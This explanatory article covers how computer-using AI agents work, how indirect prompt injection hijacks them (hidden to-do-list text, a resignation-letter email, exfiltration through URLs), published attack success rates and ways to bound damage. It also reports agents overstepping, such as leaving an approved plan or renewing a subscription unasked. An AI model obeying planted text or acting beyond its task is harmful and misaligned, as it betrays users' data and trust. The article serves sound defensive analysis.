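# Computer-using AI agents: whether to avoid them or to use them under sandboxing and permissions

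## How computer-using agents work and why web content endangers them

A computer-using agent is an AI system that operates a browser, a desktop or a command line to carry out a task. A person describes the task in ordinary language (find a cheaper electricity plan, reconcile these invoices, fix this bug), and the agent clicks, types and runs commands until it finishes or gets stuck. The actions are chosen by a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, then trained further to follow instructions. Many current models can also process images. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both sell such agents.

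Computer-using agents read a lot of text written by strangers while they work. Anyone who can put text on a web page, in an email or in a shared file can try to steer an agent that reads it. People and organisations that want the benefits of agents therefore have to decide whether to keep them away from real machines and accounts or give them limited access.

### The agent loop

The model operates the computer only through the developer's application, which carries out the actions the model requests. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Computer use tool* uses the example of saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. The application sends the model this task and a list of seventeen tools it can call, such as screenshot, left_click and type. The model replies with a line about its plan and a structured request, for instance to left-click at the point 512 pixels across and 742 down and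 then take a screenshot. The application performs the click, captures the screen and sends the picture to the model, which uses it to choose the next action. This cycle repeats without human input until the model replies in plain text without calling a tool, which ends the task.

OpenAI describes its Computer-Using Agent similarly, as a cycle of perception, reasoning and action. Each screenshot is added to the model's context, the running record of text and images that the model uses to produce its next step.

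An agent that works only within web pages can use text instead of pictures. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the application can return a page's accessibility tree, the outline of links, buttons and text boxes that screen-reading software uses. Each element has a tag, such as "ref_2", which the model can use to specify a click instead of giving a position on the screen. With a command line, the model writes a command, and the application runs it and returns the output as text.

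A single model response can also contain requests for several actions, such as a click, some typing and a press of Enter. Anthropic tells developers who want a human to confirm serious actions to place the check before each action, because one batch of actions can complete a multistep operation. The check runs in the application, outside the model. Training can make harmful requests less likely, but only software outside the model can reliably block them.

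### Four settings, by what the agent can reach

Every product uses the same loop, but products differ in which machine the agent controls and which accounts are logged in on it.

An agent in a provider's remote browser starts with the least access to the user's data and accounts. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a separate computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it keeps its own cookies and sessions and doesn't use the open tabs, saved passwords, browsing history or existing sign-ins on the user's device. At first, a misdirected agent there can steal little from the user, except through apps the user has connected to ChatGPT. It gains more access when the user signs in to websites, which several of the tasks OpenAI suggests require, such as comparing utility plans or updating accounting records. The user types the password into a form that the model cannot see, but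 the session stays signed in until it expires or the user clears it, so the agent can still use the account in later tasks.

An agent in the user's own browser starts with access to every account the user is signed in to. OpenAI's help page for the ChatGPT desktop app distinguishes the app's built-in browser, which has its own state, from a Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing profile, cookies and sessions. Anthropic's equivalent extension, Claude in Chrome, takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and whatever is visible there becomes part of the conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts, which restores some of the isolation of a remote browser.

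An agent on the user's desktop can work in any application the user lets it into, including programs with no web version. Anthropic offers this in Cowork, its product for delegated office work. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". A sandbox uses software outside the agent to limit which files, processes and network addresses the agent can reach. Instead, Claude asks permission before it enters each application, and Anthropic blocks some kinds, such as trading platforms, by default. But one application can open another. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never granted access to Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening.

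OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, spread quickly in early 2026, and some companies banned it. OpenClaw's *Browser agent tools* describes a single browser tool that lets the agent open tabs, take snapshots of a page and act on what it finds there.

On a machine without a sandbox, a coding agent with a command line has perhaps the broadest reach of any agent, since its commands can do nearly anything the user's account can do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder where the user started it. Anthropic states in its security documentation that this boundary is a permission prompt, and that a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. The user has to turn on sandboxing to have the operating system restrict commands. Claude Code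 can also run in Anthropic's cloud, where each session gets its own virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one) and limited network access by default.

Products can switch between these methods within a single task. In Cowork, Claude first tries a direct connection to a service such as Gmail or Slack, then a browser, and finally the screen. ChatGPT automatically chooses between connected apps and the cloud browser. Anyone assessing an agent therefore has to look at the connections, sign-ins and permissions switched on for it, rather than rely on the product's name.

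### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is text or an image that an attacker places in content the agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. It is "indirect" when it arrives through a page, file or message, and this is the form that matters most for agents that browse.

The weakness arises because the loop gives the model instructions and data together. A conventional program can keep them apart. When a shop's website looks up a customer's name in a database, a careful programmer sends the query and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever the customer typed. A language model has no equivalent separation, and it computes its next output from one long sequence containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the tools have returned. In Anthropic's interface, the screenshot of a stranger's web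 page reaches the model in a message with the role "user", the same role as the person's request.

The returned screenshot carries a label that marks it as the result of a tool, and OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. But the model learns from examples how to respond to cues like this label, and it can fail on cases unlike those examples. No mechanism prevents a sentence on a web page from influencing the model the way a sentence from the user does. Anthropic tells developers that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content even when they conflict with the developer's own.

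A typical attack goes through these steps:

1. The attacker writes an instruction and puts it where an agent is likely to read it. It can be invisible to people. In an example of Anthropic's, an innocent-looking to-do list contains hidden text that tells Claude to retrieve the user's bank statements and share them in the document.
2. The user gives the agent an ordinary task that leads it to the document.
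3. The application returns the document's contents to the model, planted text included.
4. The model takes the planted text for part of its task and calls for the matching tools.
5. The application receives a well-formed request, like any other, and carries it out with the user's access.

OpenAI compares the problem to scams and social engineering on the web, which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading because scams exploit human inattention and trust, which people can learn to guard against, while this flaw is in the models' architecture, which users can't repair. The article is right that users can't fix the flaw, but it understates how much training can help models too. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in one of the company's older test sets succeeded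 against its newest models. The separate slots of a database, however, also protect against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which a good test result can't guarantee.

### Why web content cannot go through a check in advance

A natural response is to inspect everything before the agent reads it. This works where the programmer knows what acceptable input looks like. A date-of-birth field can reject anything that is not a date, and if a program reads a fixed set of files, someone can review each one beforehand.

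In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI calls a web agent's attack surface, meaning all the places through which an attacker can influence it, "effectively unbounded". OpenAI's list includes emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages. Pages also change between visits, so a reviewer's approval covers only what a page contained when it was reviewed.

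A checker that could read all the text would still have trouble spotting malicious instructions, because they have no distinguishing form. "Please forward the attached contract to our accountant" is an attack in one email and a routine request from a colleague in another. Which one it is depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and a filter that has only the words cannot reliably determine either. Vendors still run such filters. They are part of what the industry calls safeguards, meaning the filters, classifiers and monitors that a vendor adds around the model, as distinct from the model's own resistance. Anthropic's classifiers scan screenshots and page text for likely injections and, when they flag one, steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic says its other precautions remain important with the classifiers in place.

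Limiting the agent to an approved list of sites reduces the number of places where an attacker can write, but the protection is limited because many useful sites exist to carry other people's words, such as reviews, comments, support tickets and mail. An attack also does not have to be a readable instruction. Fortune (2025) reported in October that a user had exploited ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, by embedding hidden "copy to clipboard" actions in buttons. The harm came from what a button did when clicked, which a scan of the page's visible text could easily miss.

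### The resignation letter

In December 2025, OpenAI published its own worked example of an attack on Atlas. The attacker was a language model that OpenAI had trained to write prompt injections against the Atlas agent. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outcomes, in this case successful attacks. Before settling on an attack, the model could send a draft to a simulator, which returned a full trace of how the agent would reason and act in response. The model then revised the draft and tried again, several times.

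One result was an email containing an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The Decoder noted that an attacker can hide such text beneath the email's signature. In the demonstration, the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent came across the email, treated the planted text as authoritative and sent the resignation letter. It never wrote the out-of-office reply.

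An outsider attempting this would need little more than the victim's email address. The attack used no stolen password or browser bug, and the user did not have to click on anything suspicious. The user had already given the agent the means to read mail, write a letter and send it, so a rule governing only whether the agent may send email would have allowed the letter. OpenAI sensibly advises people to avoid broad prompts like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", but this user's request was already narrow. OpenAI also designs its agents to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email, but it is unclear from its written account of the demonstration whether the agent asked before sending the letter.

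The case shows that the attack was possible, but it is poor evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed, because OpenAI's attacking model could learn from the agent's reasoning traces, which the company does not disclose to outside users. OpenAI found the weakness first, retrained the agent against attacks of this class, and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. The Decoder reports that the agent then caught this email and asked the user how to proceed. OpenAI has since retired the browser. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the company set August 9, 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working and pointed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. But the products that followed commonly let an agent both read mail from strangers and send mail in the user's name.

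### Attack, mistake and exceeding the task

The resignation letter is an attack through content. An agent can do comparable damage with no attacker anywhere.

A computer-using agent can make a mistake while attempting what the user asked. For example, a "type" action enters text into whatever the preceding click selected, so if the click lands slightly off, a private note meant for a document can end up in an open chat window. Anthropic instructs developers to halt a batch of actions at the first failure because later actions usually depend on earlier ones, but a click on the wrong thing may not register as a failure.

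An agent can also exceed its task by competently doing something that nobody asked for or approved. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives an example from testing of Anthropic's Chrome extension. After its plan was approved, the agent navigated to a domain outside the plan, although no one had planted an instruction to send it there.

These causes need different remedies. A classifier that detects planted instructions won't catch a misplaced click. A more exact prompt reduces mistakes and overreach but, as the out-of-office request showed, it may not stop a well-made injection. A published attack success rate is the share of attempts or test scenarios in which an attack makes the agent do what the attacker wants. It measures only attacks, so an agent with a rate of zero could still delete the wrong folder. Limits on what the agent can access apply whatever the cause. The damage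 often looks the same in each case, so identifying the cause after an incident requires a record of what the agent read and did.

### Refusal, containment and the ground between them

Refusal means not giving agents access to real machines or accounts, either in general or for a stated class of work. Containment means allowing agents but isolating them, limiting their permissions and requiring approval for serious actions. Most actual policies fall somewhere between the two.

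In August 2025, Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", took a position close to avoiding these agents altogether. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) repeated his prediction from two days earlier that putting an agent into a browser extension would prove "fatally flawed" and that nobody would find a safe way to do it. That December, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, wrote that this raised the question of whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web. Willison's narrower claim concerns only agents inside the user's own browser, so someone could accept it in full and still send an agent to read public pages from a remote browser with no accounts signed in.

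Anthropic advises developers to contain a computer-using agent by running it in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, keeping sensitive data such as login details out of its reach, limiting its internet access to an approved list of domains, and having a human confirm decisions with real consequences. These precautions make sense only if the model is expected to sometimes follow the wrong instruction or make an error of its own.

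A middle policy is to avoid agents for sensitive work and use them with containment for low-risk tasks. This is roughly what Anthropic recommends to ordinary users of its Chrome extension. It strongly advises them not to use the extension for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data, and to begin with simple research or form-filling. Judging which tasks are low-risk is hard because the danger depends on what the agent can reach while it does them. Most people would consider drafting an out-of-office reply low-risk, for example, but an agent doing it may have access to the user's email.

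## Estimating how often an attack on an agent succeeds

In May 2026, Anthropic reported the results of prompt injection tests on its model Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser. Attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Without safeguards, they succeeded in 62.8% of test scenarios. All three figures come from the same table row in the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Someone who saw only one of them could conclude that browser agents are hopeless or that they are nearly safe.

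An attack success rate is useful only if the reader knows what the agent was doing, how many tries the attacker had, whether safeguards were on, whether the attacker could adapt, and who ran the test.

### Reading a published rate

A model can be robust in one setting and weak in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes results for Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts when it was coding and in 29.7% when it was using a browser. A newer model can also be less robust than its predecessor. On a graphical desktop, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.14% of attempts, compared with 0.46% for Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.8 did better in the browser. A company that wants a coding agent needs the attack success rate for coding with the exact model it will use.

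The chance that an attack succeeds also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In Anthropic's current browser test, each scenario is a staged web environment containing a planted attack, and the attacker gets ten attempts at it. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that worked. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, so it is usually higher. The rate per attempt is more useful for an agent that comes across a planted instruction once, and the rate per scenario is more useful when an attacker can keep sending emails. Anthropic's coding and desktop tests allow 200 attempts per scenario.

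Safeguards helped Opus 4.8 far more in the browser than on the desktop. On the desktop, they lowered the attack success rate per attempt only from 7.14% to 5.11% and made no significant difference after 200 attempts. The effect also depends on the version of the safeguards. When Anthropic expanded access to its Chrome extension in November 2025, it reported that the original safeguards had lowered the success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

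Stricter filters also interrupt more legitimate work, so developers balance blocking attacks against avoiding interruptions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes updated browser safeguards with a false-positive rate fifteen times lower in real use. They let through 0.08% of attack attempts instead of 0.03%. That seems reasonable, since people tend to switch off a filter that keeps interrupting them.

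A product's attack success rate may not apply to an agent that someone else builds on the same model. VentureBeat warned buyers that the 0.5% rate for Opus 4.8 applies to Anthropic's own browser products with their full safeguards, and that developers who call the model directly don't get those safeguards.

The model's reasoning setting can change how often attacks succeed. With extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more often in the browser (31.5% of attempts, against 17.8% without thinking) but less often in coding (7.03% against 17.44%).

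Anthropic ran many of these tests itself, often with an automated attacker from Gray Swan, a security firm it partners with. A developer has an incentive to pick tests that make its models look good. But Anthropic has published results in which a new model did worse than the old one, and it has replaced tests once its models began to pass them.

### Anthropic's figures from August 2025 to July 2026

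The rows from 2025 are history, because they concern older models and weaker attacks. The 2026 rows are for models with extended thinking on.

| Date | Model or product | Setting | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (history) | Claude for Chrome, first preview | Browser | Attacks in an early test set | 23.6% without safeguards |
| November 2025 (history) | Opus 4.5 | Browser | Attacks the agent encountered, up to 100 attempts per scenario | 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with |
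| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Desktop | Single attempts | 17.8% without safeguards, 9.7% with |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Desktop | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Browser | Attempts, ten per scenario | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Browser | Attempts, ten per scenario | 3.7% without safeguards, 0% with |
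| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Browser | Scenarios broken within ten attempts | 11 of 129 without safeguards, 0 of 129 with |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Gray Swan test, including coding, desktop and tool use | Attacks succeeding within 15 attempts | 2.0% without safeguards |

The table combines results from different tests, so reading it from top to bottom does not show a trend. For example, Opus 4.8's 31.5% and Opus 4.5's 8.0% come from different tests. Opus 4.8 had reached a rate near zero on Anthropic's previous automated browser test. Anthropic then hired professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and they developed new attacks in more complex web environments. On the resulting set of 129, attacks succeeded in 40.0% of attempts against Opus 4.7, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. These three rates are comparable, and the drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is a large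 improvement.

The "with safeguards" results for Opus 5 are for auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode combines probes, which inspect incoming content for likely injections, with a classifier that can block dangerous actions. Cowork always runs the probes, but auto mode is optional. Cowork without auto mode therefore has more protection than the setup with the 3.7% rate but less than the one with the 0% rate. Anthropic gives no rate for Cowork without auto mode.

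Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, and Opus 5's rates may not carry over to it. A newer model can do worse, as Opus 4.8 did compared with Opus 4.7 on the desktop.

### How the rate grows with repeated attempts

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan results from late 2025. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten attempts, and 63% with a hundred.

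If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.047)^n

This gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Gray Swan's result is close for ten attempts but far lower for a hundred.

The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose the model resisted every attack in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. The average success rate would still be 4.7% for a single attempt, but it would reach 34% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures would also fit, so this does not prove that 37% of the scenarios were unbreakable. A single-attempt rate alone is therefore not enough to estimate a persistent attacker's chances.

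Opus 5's desktop results are even more concentrated. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and without safeguards 0.54% of them succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All of the successes were in one scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success.

Because of this clustering, an attacker gains little by persisting where the model is strong. But an attack that works once will probably work again. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios, and within those 11, more than 40% of attempts succeeded. An attacker who finds one such attack can put it on a public page, where it may affect every agent that reads it.

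The 63% figure probably overstates the danger from web content. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 has two Gray Swan charts, one covering only indirect injection and one that also counts attacks by the user, including jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The Decoder's numbers seem to come from the broader chart. In February 2026, after Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected the grading, Anthropic reported a 16.5% success rate for indirect injection alone against Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts.

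Other reports have cited the same numbers for the wrong setting. In an article comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's testing, VentureBeat presented 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% as coding results. Anthropic's coding figures for Opus 4.5 with thinking were 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200. A buyer who relied on the article would have thought the coding agent was many times easier to attack than the test found.

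Rival models did worse than Opus 4.5 on the chart that Anthropic published at its launch. Willison reproduced the chart's values for two of them. The attack success rate rose from 12.5% with one attempt to 92.0% with a hundred for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and from 12.6% to 87.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. These figures are also out of date, since both companies have released newer models.

### What zero successes in 129 scenarios can show

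With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The true success rate could still be above zero, because a low rate can produce no successes in 129 scenarios by chance.

The usual way to find the upper limit is to ask how high the true rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no successes. For 129 independent trials, that means solving:

(1 − p)^129 = 0.05

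The answer is p = 2.3%. Dividing three by the number of trials, a common shortcut, gives the same result here. The test therefore rules out a rate of 10% with considerable confidence but cannot distinguish 0% from 1%.

The limit of 2.3% is safer than one based on individual attempts. There were ten attempts in each scenario, or 1,290 in total, and counting each one separately would lower the limit to about 0.2%. But attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, as they did in the 11 broken scenarios, so they provide much less information than 1,290 independent tests would.

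The calculation also assumes that the 129 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks an agent will face, and they are not. Red-teamers developed the attacks and Anthropic selected the environments. The measured rate could be too high, because the attacks are better than most that strangers are likely to write. It could also be too low, because the red-teamers had adapted their attacks to Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic. The results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards are identical in the May and July system cards, which suggests that Opus 5 faced the same attacks. If so, the rate of zero for Opus 5 with auto mode comes from attacks built for an older model, and attacks built for that combination might succeed more often.

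The zero is still strong evidence that auto mode works against these attacks. The attack success rate against Mythos 5 was also zero with auto mode on, down from 29.7% without safeguards. The rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.08%. For both models, most of the protection came from the safeguards rather than the model itself.

Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat the probes and the classifier independently, because the probes inspect incoming data and the classifier inspects outgoing actions. Two checks surely help, but their failures may still be related. An instruction that closely resembles the user's own request could look harmless when it arrives and lead to an action that also looks harmless.

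### Attackers who adapt

A fixed collection of attacks gets easier to resist over time, because developers can train on similar examples. Anthropic's system cards warn against relying on such collections and cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025). Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero.

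In November 2025, Anthropic reported its own tests of Opus 4.5 operating a desktop computer against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. With extended thinking on, Shade failed in every scenario even after 200 attempts at each, but with thinking off, it succeeded in 28.6% of them.

Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger version of the attacker. By February 2026, the new version was succeeding against Opus 4.5, with thinking on, in 28.0% of single attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. The model was the same, so the rise from zero to 78.6% in three months came from improvements to the attacker.

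The coding tests followed a similar course. In February, Opus 4.6 had a 0% attack success rate in every configuration. By May, the standard version of Shade could no longer find successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models, so Anthropic worked with Gray Swan to train a stronger attacker against several older models. Against Opus 4.8, this attacker succeeded in 57.5% of the 40 coding scenarios without safeguards and 37.5% with them. But its success rate was still 0% against Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, when the model had thinking on.

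These automated attackers can practise on the exact test scenarios and make hundreds of attempts without anyone noticing. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually do not know the details of the system they are attacking and risk detection each time they try. This argument is good when the target is a private company system with its own instructions and tools, but weaker when it is a product anyone can buy, because an attacker can subscribe and rehearse on their own account before attacking anyone. They would still have to guess what the victim will ask the agent to do.

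Anthropic and Gray Swan also tested Opus 4.8 against human attackers in a one-week contest. Expert red-teamers competed for prizes across 12 scenarios without knowing which model they were attacking. Opus 4.8 was more robust than comparable models from other companies but less robust than Opus 4.7. Anthropic was still setting up the equivalent contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's system card. The Opus 4.8 contest left out Claude's product safeguards, so repeating it on the same terms would not test auto mode.

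### What other laboratories publish

Developers are hard to compare because they measure different things. VentureBeat reviewed what four of them had disclosed by spring 2026 and found that no two disclosures were alike.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published one robustness score, 0.963, for known attacks that arrive through connectors, the links between ChatGPT and outside services. An earlier model, GPT-5.4-thinking, scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, GPT-5.5 failed against 3.7% of them. This rate isn't comparable to Opus 5's rate per attempt in the browser without safeguards, which is also 3.7%, because OpenAI used known attacks through connectors and Anthropic used attacks that professionals had built for web environments.

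Google claimed that its Gemini 3 models resist attacks better, but gave no number, according to VentureBeat. Meta tested separate protective software on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 agent tasks, and reported that two of its filters together reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 1.75%. Because Meta was testing the filters, the result does not show how one of its models would behave in a browser.

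The best common measure is a newer Gray Swan test, which grew out of a public competition. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. They had to hijack an agent without its user noticing, and at least some attacks succeeded against every model. The test itself uses 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, all aimed at harm that is hard to undo, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unintended payments.

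| Model | Developer | Attacks succeeding within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic, which has an interest in these results, published them and helped build the test. Other developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States also helped build it, and the paper on the original competition, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has authors from OpenAI and Meta as well as Anthropic. The conditions did not obviously favour Claude, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without additional safeguards, while the other models ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with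 safeguards on. The gap between 2.0% and 20.0% is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference on these attacks.

The absolute rates are less certain. Gray Swan's test uses attacks that worked on several models during the competition, so it may miss attacks that work on only one. The collection of attacks is also fixed, and a model's rate may rise once attackers concentrate on that model. Anthropic treats the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as not comparable because participants developed the attacks partly against that model.

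### Whether prompt injection can be solved

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Seven months later, Anthropic reported its zero attack success rate. The Decoder called the result a big deal in light of OpenAI's statement, but noted that it applied only with auto mode on.

The two positions are compatible. OpenAI was writing about whether anyone can guarantee that no attack will ever work, and no finite number of failed attacks can establish that. The statement is of little use for estimating risk, because it would be true of an agent that fell for 30% of attacks and of one that fell for one in a million. OpenAI's stated aim was the more practical one of making attacks increasingly difficult and costly.

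Anthropic took much the same position in November 2025, when its lowest attack success rate in a browser was 1.4%. It wrote that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. The 2026 results lower the estimate considerably, particularly for attackers who reuse known methods. They also weaken the argument that agents must be easy to hijack because nobody can fully prevent attacks. They do not justify assuming that attacks no longer work and giving an agent access to something whose loss would be intolerable.

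### From a success rate to the chance per task

These rates all apply only after the agent has read an attack. Anthropic selects its current browser environments so that the agent always sees an attack. Most ordinary tasks presumably involve no attack, and a system card cannot show how many include one. OpenAI wrote in December that it looks for attacks across its products, but did not publish a count.

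The chance that an attacker hijacks a given task is roughly the chance that the agent reads an attack, multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds. At the 2.3% upper limit for Opus 5 with auto mode, an organisation that runs 50,000 tasks a year should expect at most about one successful hijack a year if one task in 1,000 exposes the agent to an attack. If one task in ten does, the limit rises to about 115. Both exposure rates are hypothetical, but they show that exposure can matter more than the difference between two good models.

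Exposure to attacks also varies greatly between users. An agent that reads a few government websites will probably meet few attacks. An agent that answers a public support address reads whatever strangers send, so one determined person can attack it as often as they like. For that agent, it is better to start from the success rate per scenario after many attempts and to assume that the attacker will eventually adapt.

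An organisation can partly replace these assumptions with its own measurements. VentureBeat recommends that buyers ask vendors for a separate attack success rate for each setting, with and without safeguards, and treat any setting without a published rate as untested. It also recommends that buyers run their own injection tests before deployment, because their instructions, permissions and data differ from those in the vendor's test. Even a small test can reveal a serious weakness, but 30 failures in 30 attacks would still be consistent with a true success rate of almost 10%.

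## Working out how much damage a misled agent could do

Two agents with the same attack success rate can cause very different amounts of damage. If an attacker hijacks an agent that compares electricity tariffs in a remote browser with no accounts signed in, the worst likely result is a bad recommendation. If the same model is working in an accountant's mailbox, a hijack could leak every client's tax records. Even one hijack a year might be too many for the mailbox agent, though a hundred might be tolerable for the tariff agent.

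The possible damage is also easier to work out than the chance of an attack. It depends on the accounts, files and tools the organisation has given the agent, so nobody has to predict what attackers will write.

### Reachable surface, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, uses three measures. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, what it can do with them, and where it can send things. Its effective blast radius is the harm that the enforced controls would not prevent. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

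An assessor can find all three by working through these steps:

1. List everything the agent can read, including signed-in accounts, saved passwords and folders that the task doesn't need.
2. List everything it can change, such as files, records, settings and payments.
3. List every place it can send data, counting the web addresses it can open as well as the people it can write to.
4. Mark everything on the first list that could contain a stranger's words.
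5. For each serious harm, follow the agent's actions from start to finish and look for a control that would stop them. The worst harm that no control would stop is the maximum completed effect.

The first three lists make up the reachable surface, and all the harms that survive the last step make up the effective blast radius.

A control counts in the last step only if it still works when the agent is wrong. A bank's £500 limit on each transfer counts, and so does requiring a colleague to approve each payment. An instruction telling the agent to ask first does not count, because it relies on the agent, which may have been misled.

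OpenAI's guide describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each reply. If misled, this agent could do more damage than writing a bad draft, because it reads the customer's records before anyone reviews its work, and the approval covers only the replies. If the agent can also open web pages, it can send the records to an outside server without the approver seeing anything.

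The same method can also identify harm that involves no attacker. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, so the renewal would pass both payment checks. The company would have a contract that nobody there had agreed to. An assessor who had listed only "can make payments under the limit" would have missed this, so it helps to describe effects in business terms.

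OpenAI also recommends testing capabilities in combination. Reading customer data and sending mail may each be acceptable, but an agent that can do both could leak the data. Ten capabilities form 45 pairs, so checking every combination soon becomes laborious. Simon Willison and Meta have each proposed a short rule for spotting dangerous combinations.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to fetch private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

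A single tool can supply more than one of the three. Email access provides both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to the address. Willison imagines a message that asks the assistant to forward the user's password-reset emails to an attacker and then delete them from the inbox. A connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, supplied all three. It could read private code and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could propose changes in a way that exposed the private code.

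The ways an agent can leak data are easy to overlook. If a tool can load an image or open a web address, the agent can put stolen text into the address, and whoever runs the server receives it. A link shown to the user also sends the text if the user clicks on it. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found attacks of this kind, including ChatGPT Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI. Vendors fixed most of them quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took, presumably because that was easier than making the model ignore every planted instruction.

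Willison wrote that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that has all three. Given the success rates from 2026, "easily" is too strong for the best-protected products, but a successful attack still gains the attacker just as much.

However, the trifecta covers only theft. An agent that sorts a mailbox might be able to read and delete messages but not send anything or open web pages. It passes the test because it has no way to send data out. A hostile email could still trick it into deleting every message from the user's insurer, and the user might then miss a renewal or lose the evidence for a claim. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged this gap and welcomed Meta's broader rule.

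### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised by a person or some other reliable check. A new session starts with an empty context, so hostile text from the previous one is gone.

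Deleting a message changes something, so the mail-sorting agent has all three properties, and Meta's rule requires supervision where the trifecta raised no objection.

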